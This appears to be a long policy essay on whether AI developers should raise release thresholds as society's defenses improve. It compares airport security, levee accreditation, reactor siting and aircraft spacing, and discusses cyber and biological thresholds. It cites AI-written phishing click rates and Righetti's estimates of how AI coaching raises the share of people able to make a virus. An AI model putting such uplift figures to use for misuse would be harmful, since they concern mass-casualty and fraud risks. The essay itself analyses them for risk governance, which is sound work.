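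The harm depends on the severity of attacks as well as their number. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the protected compounds increased.

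A broader review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley found a similar pattern at airports. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime policies, their meta-analysis of five studies found that tighter airport security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. When the researchers counted all the attacks together, they found no statistically significant effect. This evidence is weaker than five independent studies would provide, because four of the five used data from 1968 to 1988 and so covered many of the same events.

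Attackers also find ways around a defense without changing targets. Some hijackers smuggled plastic guns through the metal detectors, and others carried bottles of liquid that they claimed would burn. Defenders then have to improve the screening again, so a developer couldn't safely assume that an early fall in attacks would last.

These responses are substitution, not risk compensation. A driver doesn't want to crash, but feels freer to speed in a safer car. A metal detector makes hijacking harder without making the hijacker any safer, so a terrorist who wants hostages looks for an easier way to take them.

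A cap on what developers release would prevent their risk compensation but would leave attackers free to switch targets. The harm from these two responses can also add up. Suppose criminals attack banks 100 times a year and succeed 20% of the time, causing 1 unit of harm each time they succeed, or 20 units a year. The banks then halve the success rate. A developer that looked only at banks would expect harm to fall to 10 units, and under a constant-risk rule it could release a model that doubled that harm back to 20.

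But suppose half of the attacks move to hospitals, where they still succeed 20% of the time and each success does 2 units of harm. The banks now suffer 5 units and the hospitals 20, so the total has risen to 25 even before the developer responds. The more dangerous model would raise it to 50.

Attackers don't always switch. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) cites a long tradition of crime research finding that displacement is "far from inevitable" and often depends on the details of the crime. Sometimes crime also falls in places that a new measure wasn't meant to protect. A thief who wants money can choose among many victims, but someone with a grudge against one company can't. Estimates from hostage-taking in the 1970s are therefore a poor guide to how many cybercriminals would move from banks to hospitals.

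Bandyopadhyay and Sandler also describe shifts from well-protected countries to those with weaker security, which make it harder to set a threshold for open weights.

Sandler argues that policies that reduce terrorists' resources are especially effective because they should reduce every kind of attack. Releasing a more capable model can do the opposite by giving attackers a resource they can use against many targets. A developer that responds to better security at banks by releasing such a model therefore increases the danger to hospitals, which the new security does not protect.

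### What would count as evidence

No developer has publicly said that it released a more capable model because society had become better defended. Trammell suggests one possible example of compensation, but it involves developers' own protections rather than society's. Training models on people's ratings of their answers makes the models more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. But the same training makes models more useful, so companies would have wanted to release them anyway.

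The lack of a clear case is at most weak evidence that developers won't compensate. Defenses against AI misuse are still patchy, so developers have had little improvement to respond to. Trammell also warns that a response may come long after the safety work that made it possible, which would make the connection hard to see.

In some ways developers should be easier to study than drivers. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they make release decisions deliberately, under written policies and with recorded test results. A regulator could require them to state how outside defenses affected each decision. It could also forbid them to raise a threshold without approval, which is much easier than stopping every driver from paying less attention.

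The small number of companies also makes their response hard to study. Each makes only a few major releases a year, and every model differs from the last, so researchers can't average over thousands of cases as they can with drivers. An average might not matter much anyway, because if four developers stay cautious and the fifth decides that defenses are now good enough, the fifth determines what attackers can get. The reader who doubted that developers were holding back made the related point that the greatest danger may come from whichever developer least expects trouble. Agreement about the size of the risk could therefore make everyone safer even if it made some developers less cautious.

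To show that a developer had compensated, researchers would need its threshold and a list of the models it was withholding, both from before the defenses improved. They would also need an independent measure of the improvement and the record of the later decision. The company's public explanation would not be enough, since it could cite better defenses when its real reason was that it was losing customers.

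Comparing fields would help to rule out other causes when a developer relaxes its restrictions. For example, cyber defenses might improve sharply in a year when biological defenses do not. If a developer then relaxed only its cyber restrictions, and it had not changed its safeguards and no rival had made a similar release, better defenses would be the likely reason. If it relaxed restrictions in both fields, competition would be a more plausible explanation.

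OpenAI's November decision may provide a test, although it concerns training rather than release. If the company restores live internet access after networks become more secure, but its monitoring and alignment research have barely changed, that would be good evidence that a developer took more risk because outside defenses had improved.

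## What happened when other fields relaxed a limit because protection had improved?

Public authorities in three older fields have loosened a safety limit because they thought people had become better protected. Their decisions are more like raising an AI release threshold than a driver's decision to speed up is, because the authorities acted deliberately and under written rules.

| Field | Old limit | Protection credited | New limit |
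|---|---|---|---|
| Flood plains | Insurance and raised buildings in the mapped high-risk zone | A levee that can hold back a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year | Neither requirement applies behind the levee |
| Nuclear reactors | Sites far from towns | Containment buildings and emergency cooling | Case-by-case approval, in practice up to about 25 miles from a very large city |
| High-altitude aircraft | 2,000 feet of vertical separation | More accurate altimeters and automatic height control | 1,000 feet |

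The aircraft change has gone largely as planned. Levees have prevented a lot of damage, but they have also led people to build more homes on land that can still flood. After the nuclear regulators had begun to approve closer sites, they learned that one protection they were counting on could fail along with another.

### Building behind levees

American flood maps mark the land with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year, known as the 100-year flood plain. The Congressional Research Service's *Mandatory Flood Insurance Purchase in Remapped Residual Risk Areas Behind Levees* (2010) points out that two 100-year floods can come in a single year. Over a 30-year mortgage, a house on this land has at least a 26% chance of flooding (1 − 0.99³⁰). Owners with federally backed mortgages must therefore buy flood insurance, and builders must get a permit and put new houses above the expected flood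 level.

Federal flood insurance rules relax when a levee can keep out the 1% flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. FEMA, the federal emergency agency that draws the flood maps, accredits levees that others build and certify if they meet its standards for design, operation and maintenance. It then maps the land behind them as a moderate-risk zone (FEMA, 2024). Federal rules no longer require owners there to buy flood insurance, though a lender still can, according to FEMA's *Living With Levees*.

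After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the Army Corps of Engineers rebuilt the levees and then had to convince FEMA that they would hold back the surge from a storm with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that new flood maps would show the land behind the levees as protected, and that insurance rates there would be significantly lower.

Levees attract building. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared areas that got a new levee with areas that had none, and found that levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* combined records of thousands of levees with about 70 years of land-use data, and found that urban growth accelerated more on the protected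 flood plains than in the areas around them, especially in the central and western United States.

These studies measure the effect of building a levee, which isn't quite the same as the effect of FEMA relaxing its rules. The extra building might have happened even without the rule change, because the levee made the land drier. Vinnakota (2023) collected the dates of both construction and accreditation to separate their effects on insurance purchases. A similar comparison for housing would show how much of the extra building was due to the relaxed rules.

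Other evidence suggests that developers do pay attention to the official flood plain boundary. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* reports that 24% of the country's developed land lies immediately next to the regulated flood plain. It projects that about 22% of growth between 2020 and 2060 will occur within 250 meters of the boundary. However, many cities grew up beside rivers long before flood maps existed, so regulation doesn't explain all of this pattern.

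Developers have built 844,000 homes on US flood plains since about 2000, but that is a smaller share of new housing than one might expect, according to Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024). This finding covers flood plains in general, so it doesn't contradict the studies of levees. If the share is smaller because flood-plain rules discourage building, there is reason to expect more building where levee accreditation removes those rules.

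A levee can reduce flood damage even if it attracts more building, because it also makes floods rarer. Suppose a flood plain has 200 homes and floods in 2% of years, so an average of 4 homes flood per year. A levee that cuts the chance to 0.5% lowers the average to 1. If the levee also attracts 50 more homes, the average rises to 1.25, which offsets about 8% of the reduction.

The levee helps much less if floods behind it are more destructive. Suppose each flooded home suffers three times as much damage as it would have without the levee. Average yearly damage then falls from 4 units to 3 if nobody builds more, but only to 3.75 with the extra homes, which offset 75% of the reduction. At four times the damage, the levee would not reduce average damage even without new building, and the extra homes would raise it to 5.

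UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, a study of the Mississippi River system, gives some support to both parts of this example. It reports that levees increased the risk of flood damage for one-third of the homes behind them, because water that gets past a levee can do far more lasting damage. But in the levee district studied, the levees still prevented $51 million in damage per year overall.

Nicholas Pinter, a UC Davis researcher, told CapRadio (*Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk and Long Term Damage*, 2016) that levees make sense for places that are already densely built, such as downtown Sacramento. He objects to the levees around Natomas, another part of the city, because they were built to make billions of dollars of new construction possible. Developers took the profits, and residents and taxpayers carry the long-term risk.

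Floodplain rules have costs too. Ostriker and Russo point out that rules this coarse might cost more by distorting the housing market than they save in flood damage. If so, lifting them behind a good levee could be worth some extra damage.

### Moving reactors closer to cities

In the early years of nuclear power, the US Atomic Energy Commission put its reactors far from towns so that an accident would expose few people to radiation. Electricity companies wanted plants close to their customers because power lines were expensive. The commission had a legal duty to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes how it tried to do both.

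Engineers proposed using safeguards instead of distance. The most important was the containment building, a steel and concrete shell around the reactor meant to trap any radioactive material released in an accident. From 1957, nearly all new American nuclear plants had one.

The commission's 1962 siting guidance told a company to assume a major accident, estimate how much radiation would escape, and work out three distances from the result:

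- An exclusion area around the reactor, where normally nobody could live. A person who stood at its edge for the first two hours after the accident had to receive less than a set dose.
- A low population zone beyond it, with few enough residents to protect in an emergency, for example by evacuation. A person at its outer edge had to stay below the same dose for as long as the radioactive cloud took to pass.
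- The distance to the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people, which had to be at least one and a third times the distance to the edge of the low population zone.

A company could propose a closer site if it showed that extra safeguards made up for the lost distance. Con Edison, the New York City utility, tested this provision in December 1962 when it applied to build the world's largest power reactor at Ravenswood in Queens, about a mile and a half from Central Park. According to Time's *Atoms Downtown*, all eleven nuclear generators built by then stood outside heavily populated areas.

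For a reactor of that size, the commission's sample calculation gave an exclusion distance of 1 mile and a distance of 21.5 miles to the nearest large town. The exclusion area at Ravenswood measured 675 by 550 feet, and five million people were within five miles of it during the day. The whole case for the site therefore depended on safeguards. Con Edison proposed a concrete dome seven feet thick with two steel shells inside it, and pumps to push any leaking gas back in.

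Con Edison's chairman, Harland Forbes, argued that a reactor was either safe to build or it wasn't, whether an accident would affect 500 people or five million. The commission's regulatory staff disagreed, because an emergency team could evacuate a few thousand people but not several million, and a small leak in the countryside would disperse before it reached many people.

The staff ran a computer study of the design and found that people near the plant could receive more radiation than the guidance allowed, even if every safeguard worked as planned. Con Edison withdrew its application in January 1964, citing the chance to buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada, but Walker thinks the regulators' doubts played a major part.

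This did not settle how close to a city a reactor could be. In 1965, the staff asked the commissioners to rule out sites in large cities until companies had more experience with the new safeguards, which the staff thought would take about ten years. The commissioners refused, mainly because they did not want to discourage the industry. They were also about to ask Congress to extend a law that provided government insurance against nuclear accidents. The insurance would seem unnecessary if they called reactors safe enough for cities, but the public might conclude that reactors were dangerous if they banned city sites.

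So the staff set its own informal limit. It had accepted a second reactor at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, and decided to oppose large reactors at any site with more people nearby than Indian Point had. It steered one company away from a site nine miles from the center of Boston and another from a site 17 miles from Philadelphia.

Even this limit moved when the staff later approved two reactors at Zion, Illinois, because the site resembled Indian Point. The staff then used both sites as its benchmark. Zion had about 200,000 people within ten miles, 29% more than Indian Point's roughly 155,500, although the two estimates were five years apart. When an authority judges each case by how closely it resembles the last one, small exceptions can add up to a large change that nobody decided to make.

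### When the containment might not hold

In 1966, the commission's outside safety advisers were reviewing the second Indian Point reactor and another large one in Illinois when they found a weakness in the protection that had justified closer sites. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, at first about 7% of its normal output. If the cooling water drained away and the emergency cooling failed, this heat could melt the core, which holds the fuel.

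Experts were confident that the containment of earlier, smaller reactors would hold even if the fuel melted. The new reactors produced much more heat, but their makers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion, so molten fuel might burn through the concrete floor or set off an explosion strong enough to break the shell.

The commission had thought of containment as an independent last defense. To see why independence matters, suppose the emergency cooling fails in 1 of every 100 serious accidents, and the containment also fails in 1 of 100. If the failures are independent, both happen in 1 of every 10,000 accidents. If a melted core always breaks the containment, they happen together in 1 of 100, which is a hundred times as often. (These numbers are invented. Nobody had good estimates of the real ones.)

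The advisers drafted a letter that called for better emergency cooling and for designs that could survive a melted core. The commissioners asked them not to send it because they feared it would alarm the public, and set up a task force to study the problem. Six of the task force's twelve members came from the nuclear industry.

The task force reported in October 1967 that nobody could be certain the containment would survive if the emergency cooling failed. It thought the existing cooling systems were reliable enough to prevent this. The regulatory staff found that judgment too optimistic because the tests behind it were too limited. The commission published the report with a press release that barely described its contents.

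From then on, public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling, and it was not clear that emergency cooling would work. Some older plants had almost no emergency cooling. The commission planned a test reactor in Idaho to show what would happen when a reactor lost its coolant, and at first hoped to have it ready by 1965. By mid-1965, it did not expect to run the main test until 1969. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the project raised questions about whether emergency cooling was adequate, and that these questions led to controversial hearings.

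An accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in October 1966 showed that a safety device can cause a failure. The reactor contained zirconium sheets to spread out molten fuel if the core ever melted. Two pieces broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and two of the 103 fuel assemblies partly melted. Nobody outside the plant was in danger, and the reactor was much smaller than the reactors in dispute and worked differently, but its designers had not foreseen this kind of failure.

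In the most serious accident at an American nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of the core melted, but the containment held. One accident can't show that containment would always hold, especially since the operators restored cooling before the fuel could melt through the steel vessel around it.

Utilities had largely stopped proposing urban reactors by the end of the 1960s. The commission thus avoided the largest relaxation companies had asked for, but only because its staff insisted on more evidence than the commissioners were willing to require in writing.

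### Halving the space between aircraft

An aircraft's altimeter calculates height from air pressure. Pressure changes more slowly with height in thin air, so the same error in measuring it produces a larger error in height. In 1960, aviation authorities therefore doubled the minimum vertical distance between aircraft above about 29,000 feet, from 1,000 feet to 2,000. They based the choice of 29,000 feet more on how high aircraft could fly at the time than on measurements of altimeters, according to the *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

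By 1966, the authorities already expected to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft again in some regions in the near future, but it took 31 years. Early attempts failed because nobody had a clear way to calculate the added risk. Fuel shortages in the 1970s made the question urgent, since jets burn less fuel at certain heights and the wide spacing left fewer of them available. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, spacing of 1,000 feet gives 13 levels instead of 7.

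From 1982, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and four European countries studied how accurately aircraft held their heights. To decide how much risk to accept, they mostly projected past accident rates forward to about 2000, allowing for improved safety, and then assigned part of that risk to collisions between aircraft at different levels. ICAO's expert panel settled on a target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 400 million hours. Because a collision counts as two accidents, one for each aircraft, this means one collision in 800 million hours.

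The panel then worked backwards from the target to the accuracy that aircraft would need. It assumed:

- 2.5 occasions per flight hour when an aircraft passes another one flying the opposite way on the same route, one level above or below.
- A probability of 0.058 that the two are so well lined up from side to side that they would hit each other if they were at the same height.
- A probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ that height errors have used up the whole 1,000 feet between them.

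Multiplying the three numbers gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is the target. The first two were forecasts of future traffic and navigation, so the third became the requirement for aircraft. ICAO turned it into limits that engineers could check, such as allowing no more than 2 height errors in 1,000 to exceed 300 feet and fewer than 2 in 10 million to exceed 650 feet.

Better navigation increases the calculated risk. If aircraft follow their routes more precisely, two on the same route are more likely to be exactly in line, so a height error is more likely to end in a collision. ICAO therefore allows heavier traffic on routes where aircraft stray further to the side, and requires lighter traffic where they navigate very accurately. The panel noticed this because it calculated the risk of the whole system. If it had only counted improvements, it would have treated better navigation as another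 reason to relax the limit.

If the aircraft in a region hold their heights much better than required, ICAO lets the region use the margin to accept more traffic, as long as the total risk stays within the target. But it advises "great care", because the next aircraft to arrive may meet only the minimum standard. If the region had already used up its margin, the risk would then exceed the target even though every aircraft met the standard.

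The 1988 target covered only errors in holding height, not turbulence, emergency descents, or mistakes by pilots and controllers. These hazards matter more when aircraft fly closer together. With levels 1,000 feet apart instead of 2,000, a pilot who climbs 1,000 feet too far reaches the next level rather than the midpoint. When the North Atlantic became the first region to make the change, in March 1997, its planners added a second target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for the loss of vertical separation from any cause. Other regions also adopted this target.

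To qualify for the closer spacing, an aircraft needs two independent ways of measuring its height, an automatic system to hold a set height, and an alarm for departures from that height. If any of this equipment fails before the aircraft enters the airspace, the pilot has to ask for another route or height. By 2012, ICAO was reporting that the change had succeeded worldwide.

### Was the collision-avoidance system left out on purpose?

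Most airliners also carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. If the authorities had counted on it, they could have justified closer spacing with less accurate altimeters.

In Europe, Eurocontrol, the air traffic agency, deliberately left the onboard collision-avoidance system out of its risk estimate. In a technical note, RVS, a research group at Bielefeld University, examines the safety case that Eurocontrol published in August 2001. Eurocontrol assumed that the system reduces the risk of collision, so leaving it out would make the estimated risk too high, which is the safer direction for an error. ICAO did not count on the system either when it calculated height-keeping risk. Under a separate ICAO rule, the need for air traffic control in an area must not depend on whether aircraft carry such a system.

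The RVS note disputes that leaving the collision-avoidance system out of a safety calculation is always cautious. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Lake Constance and 71 people died. A controller had told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system was telling them to climb. They followed the controller, and the other crew also descended, as their own system instructed. The closer spacing didn't cause the accident, since both aircraft had been flying at the same level. But the accident showed that the system could move aircraft in ways the controller did not expect, and a calculation that ignores the system also ignores the collisions it might contribute to.

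ICAO's two targets address part of this objection. The target for all causes covers sudden climbs and descents in response to the system's alerts, although the height-keeping target does not. The *ACAS Safety Study* (2002), from Eurocontrol's ACAS Programme, also measured the system's benefit separately, under both the old spacing and the new. Europe could therefore check whether the system helped without relying on it to justify the change in spacing.

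### Why the aircraft rule held up better

Aviation had the easiest risk to measure, because every flight produces small height errors. Collisions are too rare to count, since a region whose aircraft flew 10 million hours per year would expect only one every 40 years at the all-causes target. A statistical model can instead use thousands of small height errors to estimate how often a very large one will occur. The estimate still depends on the model, because nobody observes enough errors of 1,000 feet to check it directly.

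The nuclear regulators had nothing comparable and never managed to state how many miles of distance a given safeguard was worth. They judged a design by whether it could withstand the worst accident they considered believable, so their conclusions changed whenever experts came to consider a worse one believable. In 1967, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the British expert F. R. Farmer proposed a curve setting the largest acceptable release of radiation for an accident of any given probability. By then the commission had been approving closer sites for several years.

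The 1% standard that flood officials use covers the chance that water gets past a levee, but not how many people live behind it. Developers can build ten thousand homes there without affecting the levee's accreditation, although a failure would then do far more damage. An equivalent change in aviation would count against the ICAO target, because more traffic means more passings per hour and a higher estimated risk.

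FEMA's rule was also "all-or-nothing", as the National Academies' *Treatment of Levees Within the National Flood Insurance Program* describes it. A levee that barely met the standard exempted everyone behind it from the insurance requirement, but if a levee barely missed the standard, FEMA mapped the area as if the levee didn't exist. FEMA has since introduced more detailed modeling that gives partial credit to levees that fall short. This makes the maps more accurate, but a levee that meets the standard still removes the requirement completely.

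Another weakness of accreditation is that it removes the protections people would need if the levee failed. A raised house may stay dry when water comes over the levee, and insurance pays for repairs if the house floods. FEMA's *Community Officials* warns that flooding could be "catastrophic" if an accredited levee fails and encourages residents to buy low-cost insurance, but the people most confident in the levee are the least likely to take this advice. The aviation authorities kept their extra layer of protection, since aircraft still carry the collision-avoidance system and the calculation doesn't rely on it.

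The fields also monitored different things after the change. Under ICAO's rules, regions assess the risk at least once a year, and if it exceeds the target, they should find the causes and act. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) found that the airspace the agency monitors met the all-causes target in 2023, more than 25 years after the first region made the change. FEMA requires levees to keep meeting its engineering standards, but it doesn't require regular estimates of the losses if a levee fails.

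A target can also delay a change. African countries planned to adopt the closer spacing in September 2006, according to *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean* (2005), a study by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. They still had not done so in February 2008, when ICAO's *AFI RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case* (2008) said that meeting the numerical target was not enough. It identified 28 hazards in normal operation and another 20 during the switch, and required each country to have a safety plan.

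These comparisons favor aviation partly because its problem was simpler. Engineers can test an altimeter thousands of times, and making altimeters more accurate doesn't lead anyone to attack them. The airlines also shared the risk, since a collision would destroy their own aircraft. We can't tell from three cases how much of aviation's success came from good rules and how much from having a simpler problem.

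The aircraft rule is also the easiest to reverse. A controller can keep 2,000 feet of vertical space around an aircraft with a broken altimeter, or keep an unapproved aircraft out of the airspace. A region could return to the old spacing if the risk rose too high. The airspace would lose capacity and aircraft would burn more fuel, but no physical obstacle would prevent the change.

FEMA can reverse its decision to accredit a levee. The land behind it then goes back into the high-risk zone, where most lenders require insurance, according to FEMA's *Be an Informed Resource*. But the houses are already there, often built lower than the rules would have allowed, and their owners have good reason to resist. When two stretches of levee in Pennsylvania lost their accreditation, the head of the local flood authority called the possible insurance costs an "economic tsunami", according to The Dallas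 Post's *Step needed to prevent major flood insurance hikes*. The authority worked to regain the accreditation, and after a two-year analysis the Army Corps recommended restoring it without requiring any changes to the levees. That may well have been the correct engineering judgment, but officials would have faced the same pressure if it weren't.

The nuclear regulators could add protection to reactors but could not move them. After the 1966 discovery, companies agreed to improve emergency cooling in plants under construction, and the regulators' staff told owners of older plants to review theirs urgently. Indian Point's last reactor, 24 miles from New York City, ran until 2021.

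## How could a threshold rise without giving back the whole gain?

If a release threshold rises more slowly than defenses improve, the public keeps part of the gain. A rule's pass-through is the share of an improvement in defenses that it turns into a higher threshold. Pass-through is 100% under the constant-risk rule and zero if the threshold never moves. The rule of one half used below is an inference from the arithmetic, not a published proposal.

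### Keeping half the improvement

In the earlier worked example, each step of capability doubles the harm, the limit is 8 units, and the threshold starts at step 3. New defenses are then estimated to stop 75% of the harm, so a constant-risk rule raises the threshold to step 5. If the defenses stop only 50%, the move to step 5 doubles the harm from 8 units to 16.

With half pass-through, the threshold rises one step instead of two. If the estimate is right, harm at step 4 is 4 units, and the public is safer than before. If the defenses stop only 50%, harm is 8 units, and the public is no worse off than before.

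| Threshold | Harm if defenses stop 75% | Harm if defenses stop 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 (no move) | 2 | 4 |
| Step 4 (half the move) | 4 | 8 |
| Step 5 (the full move) | 8 | 16 |

In general, if a developer believes that defenses stop a share *d* of the harm, a pass-through of *p* lets the threshold rise by *p* × log₂(1/(1 − *d*)) steps. If the estimate is correct, harm falls to its old level multiplied by (1 − *d*)^(1 − *p*). In this example, half pass-through offsets only one-third of the safety gain, because harm falls by 4 units with the threshold at step 4 and would have fallen by 6 if the threshold had not moved.

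The drawback is that nobody gets the step 5 model. Suppose again that each step is worth as much to the public as avoiding 5 units of harm. Moving from step 3 to step 4 adds 2 units of harm if the defenses are as good as hoped and 4 if they are not, so it is worthwhile either way. Moving to step 5 adds another 4 units or 8, for a net gain of 1 or a net loss of 3. The developer should therefore move to step 5 only if it is at least 75% sure that the defenses are as good as hoped.

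Half pass-through doesn't protect against every error. If the defenses stop only 25% of the harm, step 4 still does 12 units, which is above the limit.

### A danger whose defenses have not improved

A new general-purpose model is usually stronger in several fields at once. Suppose the 8 units in the example are biological harm and the step 3 model also causes 2 units of harm through cyberattacks, for a total of 10. Cyber harm also doubles with each step, and computer security has not improved.

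If DNA screening stops 75% of the biological harm and the threshold moves to step 5, biological and cyber harm are 8 units each, so the total rises from 10 to 16. With the half move, each is 4 units, so the total falls from 10 to 8. Screening DNA orders doesn't protect a hospital with unpatched computers, so better biosecurity can't justify releasing a model that is also better at breaking into those computers.

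A threshold could rise without giving back the whole gain if each danger had its own limit and a model had to meet all of them to be released. Companies already have separate capability thresholds for biology and cybersecurity, and Koessler and colleagues say that a company or regulator has to decide which type of risk a threshold covers before deciding how much to accept. One can infer from this practice that better defenses in one field should raise only that field's threshold.

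Strict separation can block a model that would reduce total harm. If the cyber limit is 2 units, it rules out the step 4 model, although that model would cut total harm from 10 to 8. A single limit on total harm would allow the release, but then people exposed to cyberattacks would suffer more so that others could be safer from disease. Which limit is better depends on whether the public accepts that tradeoff.

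Filters can sometimes make the choice unnecessary. A developer could release the step 5 model with its biological filter relaxed and its cyber filter in place. The total stays at 10 if the cyber filter keeps cyber harm to 2 units, but it is 16 if users get around the filter. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards, so a developer should plan for 16.

The half move also leaves too little margin for both problems at once. If the biological defenses stop only 50% and cyber defenses have not improved, step 4 causes 8 units of biological harm and 4 of cyber harm, for a total of 12.

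### Thresholds that rise without a decision

Some cyber thresholds already move with defenses because of how companies worded them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the main developers' thresholds. Meta's 2025 framework concerns models that can find and exploit critical flaws in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". If defenders patch faster, a model has to be more capable to meet that description. The same is true of OpenAI's Critical level, which refers to "hardened" systems. These thresholds rise as software becomes harder to attack, without anyone deciding how much of the improvement to keep.

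A developer could prevent this by also testing each new model against a fixed set of targets from a stated year, as OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. This is another inference. The fixed targets would gradually stop resembling current systems, so the developer would have to pay for two sets of tests, one on the fixed targets to measure the model's capability and one on current systems to measure what it could do to them.

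Thresholds can also drift because many companies, as Jackson and colleagues point out, ask how much a new model adds to the AI systems already available. Each addition may look small, and the comparison can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. American nuclear regulators had a similar problem when they judged each reactor site by its resemblance to the last one.

Thresholds can drift more easily when their wording is vague. Companies use terms such as "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them, which Jackson and colleagues think could lead to "ever-shifting thresholds". Numerical thresholds are harder to reinterpret. For example, the AI company Magic asks whether a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten. An early OpenAI framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled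 people's productivity at key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped that test.

### Which defenses should count?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current work on resilience largely untested, which suggests that a rule should count only defenses that are in use and have passed a realistic test. This is also an inference, but email filters show why this requirement matters.

In an experiment that Jackson and colleagues describe, people clicked on 54% of phishing emails that an AI system had researched and written for them, compared with 12% of ordinary phishing emails. The same researchers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recognize 97.25% of phishing emails without flagging any genuine ones.

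Suppose criminals send 1,000 emails. Ordinary emails get 120 clicks and AI-written ones get 540. If a filter that good protects everyone, only about 15 clicks remain, so the defense appears to do far more than cancel the new danger. But if it protects half the recipients, there are about 277 clicks, more than twice the original number. The filter would have to cover about 80% of recipients to bring clicks back to 120. (This assumes that the emails it misses are no more persuasive than the rest.)

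A test should also let the attackers use the model that the developer wants to release, because a defense that stops 75% of today's attacks might stop a much smaller share of the attacks that follow the release. Some newer detection systems are up to 98.9% accurate but remain vulnerable to messages designed to fool them. Jackson and colleagues suggest measuring how much a detector's accuracy drops when it faces AI-personalized emails instead of standard ones.

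In biology, the gap between having a defense and using it is wider. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that even a government with far more computing power than its attackers may have a harder time making and distributing a vaccine than the attackers have designing and using a biological weapon. It adds that work on resilience can't scale up until somebody builds and funds the infrastructure. An AI system that can design a vaccine quickly therefore shouldn't get much credit as a defense until people can get the doses.

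Under this rule, the public has to wait for useful models until slower hospitals and governments catch up. The rule also gives developers a reason to help them, since a company that paid for filters or DNA screening could release its model sooner. This is a better incentive than one that rewards the announcement of a new defense.

### Estimating cyber defenses

To apply any of these rules, someone has to estimate how much harm the defenses stop. For cybersecurity, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables, each with several possible states and a probability for each state. An arrow from one variable to another means the first changes the probabilities of the second.

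The email calculation is a very small network of this kind. Whether a recipient has a filter affects whether the email arrives, which affects whether anyone clicks on it. The Berkeley group's illustrative network for phishing also includes how credible the message is, how well the AI system writes and who the attacker is. It has separate variables for defenses, such as the detection rate, the quality of email filtering and how quickly defenders adapt.

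Analysts could get the numbers by recording how long organizations take to contain an attack, how often they update their detection systems, and whether retraining staff still helps. Jackson and colleagues also want estimates of what each defense costs and how likely organizations are to install it properly.

When data are scarce, the analyst can start the network from expert opinion, counted as a certain number of observations. Suppose experts believe that a filter stops 90% of attacks, and the analyst counts their opinion as 20 observed attacks, 18 of which were stopped. Field tests then find that the filter stops 56 of 80 attacks. The combined estimate is 74 out of 100. The network then updates every variable that depends on the filter.

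An analyst can also change one variable at a time to see which defense reduces risk most. By extension, a regulator could find how far a constant-risk rule would let the threshold rise by entering the measured improvement in defenses, then raising the capability variables until the risk reached its limit. The Berkeley group doesn't propose this calculation, but its sample threshold does take defenses into account. A model crosses it if it changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can stop the attacks and recover from them, or if it causes some other rapid or dramatic shift in the threat.

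The published network is only an illustration and is nowhere near ready to set a threshold. Jackson and colleagues found plenty of relevant reports, but no standard method for converting test results into probabilities. There is little or no data on some AI-enabled attacks, and industry reports may exaggerate a threat because their publishers sell protection against it. Many practical networks also treat each stage of an attack as either a success or a failure, which leaves out partial successes. Analysts would have to regularly review the links between variables as well as the numbers, because attackers may start using a route the diagram doesn't contain.

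### Estimating defenses against bioterrorism

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), a researcher at the AI governance nonprofit GovAI, multiplies six numbers to estimate the yearly deaths from engineered epidemics started by individuals or groups of up to five people. He counts only epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people. He compares current conditions with a future in which AI systems coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning.

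Where the table gives three values, they are for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and others.

| Input | Now | With AI coaching | Defenses that could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same | None |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | None |
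| Share of those who would also succeed in practice | 67%; 26%; 26% | Same | DNA screening, policing |
| Number per million who would try in a year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | Deterrence |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | Detection, quarantine |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Vaccines, drugs |

Righetti discusses screening, policing and quarantine. The entries for deterrence, vaccines and drugs are inferences. Righetti's summary tables label the third input the share of people "caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as a success rate.

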